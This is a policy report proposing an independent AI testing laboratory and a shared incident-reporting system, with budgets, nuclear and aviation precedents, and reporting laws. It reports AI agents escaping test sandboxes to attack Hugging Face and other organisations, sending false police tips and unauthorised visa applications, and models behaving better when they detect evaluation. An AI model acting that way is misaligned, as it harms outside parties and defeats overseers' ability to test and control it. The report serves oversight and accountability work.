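From the second week to the fifth, the team tests the model on sealed machines with no internet connection. The isolation has to work, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that should have contained them. Some staff run the secret question sets. Others spend days trying to get the model to help with an attack and compare its work with the human baselines.

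If a model never tries to switch off its monitoring in 3,000 independent trials, the usual upper limit on its true rate of attempts, with 95 per cent confidence, is about 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 attempts in every million uses. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, and the team's report should print it next to the result. It assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in the test.

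The team writes its report in the sixth week. In the seventh, the firm can correct factual errors and ask the laboratory to withhold trade secrets, but it can't change the conclusions. The supervising agency settles any dispute over redactions in the eighth week. It also decides whether to restrict the model's release.

The laboratory publishes its report on the day the model goes on sale. The report gives a rating for each danger, the uncertainty in each rating and a list of tests that the laboratory could not run. If the firm uses the model internally without selling it, the laboratory publishes the report after three months. A significant update to the model triggers a shorter retest.

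Eight weeks is almost twice the 30 days in Hassabis's plan, and developers would object that a rival outside the scheme could overtake them. Developers could shorten the wait by submitting a nearly finished version. The laboratory would then repeat only the most important tests on the final model.

### An illustrative budget

The laboratory in earlier examples cost $120 million a year and ran 40 tests. The table shows one way to spend that money. The figures are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from an existing laboratory.

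| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 150 people at $400,000 each, including benefits | $60 million |
| Security, legal and office staff | 50 people at $200,000 each | $10 million |
| Computing | About 900 advanced chips, rented all year at $2.50 an hour each | $20 million |
| Buildings and protection against theft | A fixed allowance | $10 million |
| New tests and human baselines | Payments to outside specialists | $10 million |
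| Repeat tests by outside evaluators | 12 tests at $500,000 each | $6 million |
| Unexpected costs | About 3 per cent of the total | $4 million |
| **Total** | | **$120 million** |

Suppose 100 of the technical staff run tests and the other 50 build new ones. Each test occupies twelve people for 30 working days, so 40 tests a year take 14,400 working days. The 100 testers can work about 22,000, which leaves about a third of their time for training, retests and busy periods when several firms submit models at once. Each model runs on the machines for four weeks, so about three would be running at any moment if firms spread their releases evenly.

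Pay is the least certain assumption. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the limit on most government pay, and senior researchers at least five times that limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. That limit is roughly $200,000, so the laboratory's assumed pay of $400,000 would match an offer to a new PhD but fall far short of an offer to a senior researcher. Doubling the pay of technical staff would raise the budget by half, to $180 million.

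If developers paid only for machines and buildings, as a strict reading of Nguyen and colleagues' plan implies, they would contribute $30 million and someone else would have to provide the other $90 million. It would be more practical for a public grant to provide $10 million for the new tests and baselines, plus a small extra sum for the panel that sets standards, and for a levy on developers to cover the remaining $110 million. Developers would then pay the salaries of the people who test their products, which is tolerable only because they couldn't choose those people or stop paying them.

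### Where the laboratory could fail

The whole process depends on access. When OpenAI controlled access after the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit got six days at the company in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The laboratory's charter should list the information that every developer must provide, and the laboratory should publish how many requests each developer refuses.

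Employees must be free to talk as well. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, such a case can make other employees more cautious. A statute could protect anyone who gives the laboratory relevant information through an approved channel, but not people who leak trade secrets elsewhere.

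Some findings will be dangerous to publish, such as a working method for attacking a power station. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing a rating, giving the findings to the developer in confidence and sharing classified details with the government, under rules agreed before the first such discovery. They warn that officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. The charter could require a public rating even when all the evidence behind it is secret. It could also let a small group of cleared officials suggest threats to test for, while the laboratory writes the tests.

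The risk of theft may be the best argument against building the laboratory. It would hold unreleased models from every leading developer, so a spy who broke in could steal several companies' work at once. The laboratory can limit the loss by deleting each model once its tests are over. If a test needs repeating, the firm can resubmit the model and staff can check its digital fingerprint to confirm that it is the same one. For the most valuable models, laboratory staff could take their own sealed machines to the developer's building, although this would make it easier for the developer to interfere with the test.

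More money won't immediately produce more experts, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers lend engineers to build the shared tools while the government trains new evaluators through scholarships. The borrowed engineers could safely build software, but they should leave before the laboratory receives a rival's model. Evaluators also need career paths that don't lead to jobs at the companies they have just examined. OpenAI's arrangements with its assessors already include a cooling-off period, similar to the one-year wait for people who leave the laboratory.

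Finally, test questions become harder to keep secret the more they are used. If the laboratory used a question in every test, forty models a year would receive it, and the records of any model's work might reveal it to the developer. The laboratory could replace a third of its questions each year and use some only once. New questions won't help if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed models' behaviour changing when they were aware of evaluation or oversight. Evaluators can check for this by reading records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, which is another reason to guarantee access to those records.

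### A public laboratory or a private market

A public laboratory could run the same tests without money from developers. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for a National AI Laboratory would set it up as a federally funded research centre, in which a private organisation runs a laboratory under a long-term arrangement with a government agency. Such a centre can pay its staff more than the civil service can. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, one such centre, has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or less than $190,000 per person. The figure for the illustrative laboratory is $600,000 because it has to pay for many more chips and compete harder for staff.

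Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up after the government first announced them. The Federation acknowledges past complaints about government micromanagement and about centres drifting from their missions. The annual budget is a larger problem, because a legislature that gives CAISSI $10 million may not give a new laboratory twelve times as much, and an administration that dislikes a finding can propose a cut. Britain, however, already spends about two-thirds of the illustrative budget on its public institute, and a government that spends that much has less need for private capital.

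In a private market, several evaluators would compete for developers' business. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for a voluntary version of Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, which developers would join in return for customers' trust and more legal certainty. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* proposes that CAISSI decide how much risk is acceptable, with advice from security agencies and outside experts. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, expects some demand for audits to come from business customers and insurers. An insurer could refuse to cover a company that relied on an unaudited model, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) explains.

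This market would probably test products' reliability well, because buyers lose money when a product is unreliable, but it would be worse at testing for catastrophic risks. A bank that buys a model has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, and an insurer's loss is capped by its policy limit. The Washington Examiner article says the voluntary schemes now forming cover everyday risks, such as unreliable business agents and chatbots that harm teenagers.

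The case for a mixed-ownership laboratory is strongest where the government won't pay for long and the danger falls mostly on people who aren't customers. Its levy can outlast a change of administration, and private evaluators could rent its machines instead of each building their own. But its main advantage over today's arrangements would be a legal right of access, and Congress could give accredited evaluators that right immediately, without creating a corporation. METR and others could then work under the new terms during the year or two it would take to build the laboratory.

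## Building a shared system for AI incidents

Even a laboratory with full access will miss some faults, which developers will discover only when something goes wrong. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised scope, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident. Other developers can learn from both, but the developer involved has good reasons not to disclose them.

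Suppose each of the laboratory's five firms has one serious incident. Reporting it costs a firm $10 million in legal fees and lost business, and saves each of the other four $8 million because they can fix the same fault in time. If all five report, each firm receives four warnings and gains $22 million overall. But a firm that hides its own incident while the other four report theirs gains $32 million.

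A levy does not solve this problem, because the firm is withholding information rather than money. The system itself would be cheap. Twenty analysts at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, and lawyers and secure computers perhaps $4 million more. The total of $12 million is a tenth of the illustrative laboratory's budget. The designer's main job is to ensure that firms lose less by reporting incidents or more by staying silent.

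Legal protection can persuade a firm to report an incident that may come out anyway. Suppose a firm would lose $40 million if an outsider exposed its silence, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of that. Silence then costs $8 million on average, less than the $10 million cost of reporting. Protection that cut the cost of reporting to $3 million would make reporting cheaper than silence. If the firm is sure that nobody will find out, only a legal duty with penalties, or conscience, will make it report.

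Candid incident reports create legal risk for the companies that write them. A report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The Justice Department now has a task force to organise its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

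Experts still want firms to share information and incidents. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways of improving AI security. Sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

### How nuclear operators share their failures

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but realised their mistake in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor wanted to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months later they made much the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

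The U.S. nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. INPO's staff and engineers on loan from other operators inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn how each other's plants scored at a closed annual meeting. INPO also collects reports of mistakes and equipment failures, sends warnings to every plant, and checks at later inspections whether each plant has acted on the most important ones.

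NEIL, an insurer that the operators own together, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants a similar arrangement for AI, in which one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover a few large developers against catastrophes. Trout doubts that this would happen without a law requiring the insurance.

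INPO has also relied on the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the top executives left.

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, and by 2010 it usually went a whole year without doing so. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from INPO, because the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period and operators had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Every operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. INPO and the regulator also failed for years to notice acid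 damage to the reactor's steel lid at Davis-Besse. When workers found it in 2002, the acid had eaten almost through the lid.

INPO probably made plants safer, because its inspectors could spread good practice in a way that government inspectors checking for violations could not. AI developers would find INPO harder to copy. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another their weaknesses. An AI developer that shows its weaknesses to rivals may help them win contracts.

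### How aviation gets people to confess

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low the controller's clearance allowed them to fly. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports the next year. The person reporting writes their name on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts can phone them for more details, then send the strip back and keep no record of the name.

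If a pilot reports a mistake within ten days and the FAA learns of it another way, the FAA can still record a violation but normally waives the fine or suspension. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. Pilots therefore benefit directly from reporting, and NASA has received well over a million reports.

Since 2007 airlines have also pooled flight data and their employees' safety reports in a programme called ASIAS. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds and analyses the data. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot see a rival's figures. A board with members from government and industry decides what MITRE may study, and nobody may use the data to punish an airline.

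Collecting data achieves little unless somebody is required to act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that the government already had records of 15,214 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come close together near that airport, including 85 when they were extremely close.

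Anonymity also protects a pilot better than it would protect an AI developer. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a description of the incident may be enough to identify the firm.

### Security centres and their funding

Companies in many industries share warnings about hackers through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. Banks founded theirs in 1999 and pay annual fees that rise with their size. In 2026 AT&T and seven other communications companies set up another as a non-profit, with their security chiefs as its first board, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026).

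In the energy industry, the oil and gas centre charges its members fees. The electricity centre belongs to NERC, which writes reliability rules for the North American grid and funds the centre through a levy it collects under federal law. NERC can also penalise power companies, so it keeps the centre's staff separate from its enforcement staff. Otherwise, a company might hesitate to tell the centre about a weakness that broke NERC's rules.

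Fees have been enough to fund several of these centres because their members face the same attackers. A bank that reports an attack is usually the victim, but a developer whose model attacked somebody else is reporting its own failure, so it has more to lose. The security centres are therefore better evidence that firms will pay for warnings than that developers will supply them.

### Reporting duties for AI developers

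Three governments already require some AI incident reports or soon will.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an urgent report can go to another suitable authority |
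| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| European Union's AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |

These laws leave large gaps. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, yet California officials said the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Most of California's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European law does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another.

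GovAI, a research organisation, wants the laws to cover near misses, and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which records developers must keep, and a trial of legal protection for firms that report early and candidly. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) propose extending reporting beyond the largest developers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that freely available models could power a computer worm, a program that spreads from one machine to another. The worm's users would not need an account with any frontier developer, so a system limited to those firms might never receive a report of it.

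### Voluntary exchanges and the missing centre

The White House called for an AI information-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, in July 2025. It gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the National Cyber Director's office, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In February 2026 a senior cybersecurity official said discussions were continuing and he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not appear to have opened by early December. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, had proposed the simpler course of using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

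Several other exchanges cover part of the work. One is the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint safety group, which shares information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. It does not take part in mandatory incident reporting, according to NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

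In July 2026 the government launched Gold Eagle, a way for AI companies, banks and utilities to coordinate their defences (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It collects flaws that AI systems have found in software, removes duplicates and helps the software's owners repair the flaws (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). A software company can patch a flaw in its code, but there may be no patch for the behaviour of a model that leaves its test environment.

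The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes closest to the shared incident system that AI developers lack. An alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, convened by the chip maker Nvidia, proposed it in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that the draft calls for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and independent governance that no single vendor can control. Because SAFE is designed for learning without blame or enforcement, it could not force a reluctant developer to report.

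Officials have moved towards a federal system since October. The administration's AI task force warned developers not to delay notification, and one of its leaders, Emil Michael, is designing a way for developers to report breaches and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting.

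The day after that meeting, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an attacker tricked the agent, the event does not count. The definition gives developers a common test for deciding what to report. Hoefer notes that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

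### Who knew what in 2026

The incidents of 2026 show how slowly developers learned about their own models. In the table, the dates of the visa applications and the police tip come from Hoefer. The other dates come from OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack and Anadolu Agency's account of what Anthropic disclosed in July.

| What happened during testing | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned |
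|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April | Apparently only after the Hugging Face attack | 30 July |
| An Anthropic model sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website | May and August | Not public | October |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide | July | Late September | The police heard in early October |

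In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and promised to publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

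Anthropic's first breach came more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic had noticed it at once and warned its rivals within 15 days, OpenAI would have had about eight weeks to check whether its own test systems were properly sealed. OpenAI might have ignored the warning, or checked and still missed the weakness. But Matias and Zhang write that after the Hugging Face attack, other firms quickly identified similar incidents that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. A warning in May might have prompted the same search before July.

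A duty to report would not have produced that warning, because Anthropic does not seem to have known about the breaches in time. The police tip went unnoticed for about two months, even though Anthropic had disclosed other incidents in July. Some of the visa applications also came after that disclosure. If Anthropic had spotted the May applications, it could have prevented the later ones without help. A reporting system must therefore make developers search their records, both routinely and whenever a rival reports something new.

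### One report from intake to publication

Suppose a mixed-ownership institution runs the system, with money from the five firms and a charter from Congress. One firm discovers that a model under test has been sending requests to a real hospital's booking system for two days. The model changed no appointments. The firm stops the test and saves the test records.

**Intake.** The firm sends a one-page report within 48 hours and a full account within 15 days. The first report gets the warning out early, and the later deadline gives the firm time to investigate instead of guessing. The NIST slides warn against timetables that leave no time for thorough analysis. Employees can also report directly, in case their managers choose not to.

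The institution has to decide how serious an event must be before firms have to report it. If each firm sent 200 reports a year, mostly near misses, and each report took three days to analyse, they would take up 3,000 of the twenty analysts' 4,400 working days. A lower threshold could make the serious reports hard to find among the minor ones.

The firm also has to tell the hospital on Monday. The federal guidance calls for developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including parties that were not its final target, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. A fixed deadline of 24 hours would protect them better. The hospital may then tell a newspaper, but the firm's wish for secrecy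 is a poor reason not to tell the hospital.

Two intake officers remove the names of the firm, the model and the hospital before anyone else reads the report, but rivals may still be able to identify the firm. Each rival knows that it did not file the report, so it has a one in four chance of guessing who did. If only two firms test models on booking systems, the other one knows for certain. The officers can also describe the hospital as "an outside organisation" and leave out the date, but this makes the report less useful.

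NASA's analysts permanently remove the reporter's name from their records. The institution should instead keep the name under seal so that it can check later that the firm has fixed the fault, although a court could order it to disclose the name.

**Analysis.** The analysts work out whether the model acted without instructions or somebody tricked it, and look for similar reports. In this case they find that the test machines had an internet connection that staff believed they had closed, and that another firm had a near miss with the same cause in the spring.

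Most reports need no more than this. For a serious incident, the institution sends its own investigators, who can read the developer's records and interview its staff. An investigation may take months, so the analysts should not wait for the result before warning anyone.

**Alert to rivals.** By Friday, the institution sends all five firms instructions for checking their own machines, without naming the firm that reported the incident. The alert contains no release dates or customer details, which keeps it within competition law. Each firm must reply within two weeks saying what it checked and found, and the institution's inspectors verify a sample of the replies, much as INPO does.

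The institution should send urgent alerts to every developer, even though limiting them to paying firms would encourage firms to join. The public would suffer if a small developer repeated a mistake because it had not paid for the alert. Fees or a levy should fund the database and the analysts. Alerts also take up engineers' time. If each one took $50,000 of that time at each firm, 100 alerts a year would cost the five firms $25 million, about twice the institution's own budget. The institution should therefore mark the few alerts that need immediate action.

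**Notice to government.** The institution fills in the forms for California, New York and the European Union where their laws apply, so the firm does not describe the same event three ways. The firm must still meet the deadlines. The NIST slides advise designers not to let information-sharing trigger a reporting duty by accident, so the charter should say whether the firm's reporting deadlines start when an analyst discovers an incident.

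The harder choice is whether officials should learn the firm's name. They need it to punish a reckless developer, but a firm that expects punishment may report less. The institution could name the firm when a law already requires the firm to report, and leave the name out when it passes on near misses. It should also warn officials about patterns in the reports, and the agency should have to reply in writing so that no one can ignore a warning like the one in the helicopter data.

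The natural recipient of incident reports in Washington is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but Congress was asking in August why the centre no longer published its findings, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The shared institution should therefore keep a copy of every report and the right to publish.

**Publication.** After 90 days, or sooner if all the firms have fixed the fault, the institution publishes a summary that explains the cause and the remedy but omits details that would help an attacker. The summary names the firm if the incident affected an outsider, as this one did, but keeps near misses anonymous. Customers have a fair claim to know which companies' models have reached other people's computers, and the hospital could reveal the name anyway. Some developers will still object that naming firms punishes them for reporting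 honestly.

### What needs a statute

Five willing firms could build much of this system by contract.

| Feature | Can a contract supply it? | What a statute adds |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Yes, for firms that sign | A duty on every frontier developer, with penalties |
| Forms, deadlines and alerts | Yes | Little |
| Secrecy among the members | Yes | Protection from public-records requests |
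| Funding | Yes, through fees | A levy on firms that stay out |
| Access to records after an incident | Yes, for firms that sign | Access to other firms' records, and punishment for destroying them |
| Leniency from regulators | No, but an agency can adopt it as a policy | Leniency that the next administration can't withdraw alone |
| Protection from outsiders' lawsuits | No | A rule that keeps reports out of court |
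| Protection for employees who report | Partly | A right to sue an employer that retaliates |

Agencies have begun to consider leniency. In November, members of the task force asked agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. That would not stop private lawsuits, which may last years and which a firm must consider when deciding whether to report an incident.

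Existing laws offer limited help. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats has survived on short extensions, one of which lasted until the end of January 2026, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. As of November, it was due to expire again in December. Congress wrote the law with hackers in mind, so it may not cover a model that misbehaves without attacking anything. The Department of Homeland Security's new forum for critical industries omits the liability protection that its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

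Protecting incident reports from public-records requests is an easier problem. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit let the nuclear regulator withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, because INPO did not normally release them to the public. California's law already exempts AI incident reports from the state's public-records act.

Protection from lawsuits needs the most care, because it could leave victims without compensation. Congress faced the same problem with hospitals in 2005, when it barred most courts from using the reports that hospitals send to patient-safety organisations. Patients who sue can still obtain the original medical records. An AI statute could likewise protect the report but let victims' lawyers obtain the developer's logs. A firm should lose the protection if it reports late without a good reason, hides part of what it knows or destroys records.

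The firms could begin with a contract while Congress debates the rest. Early reports would show how many incidents there are and which protections firms ask for. But a developer that expects to look bad would be the least likely to sign, and its incidents may be the ones the others most need to hear about.
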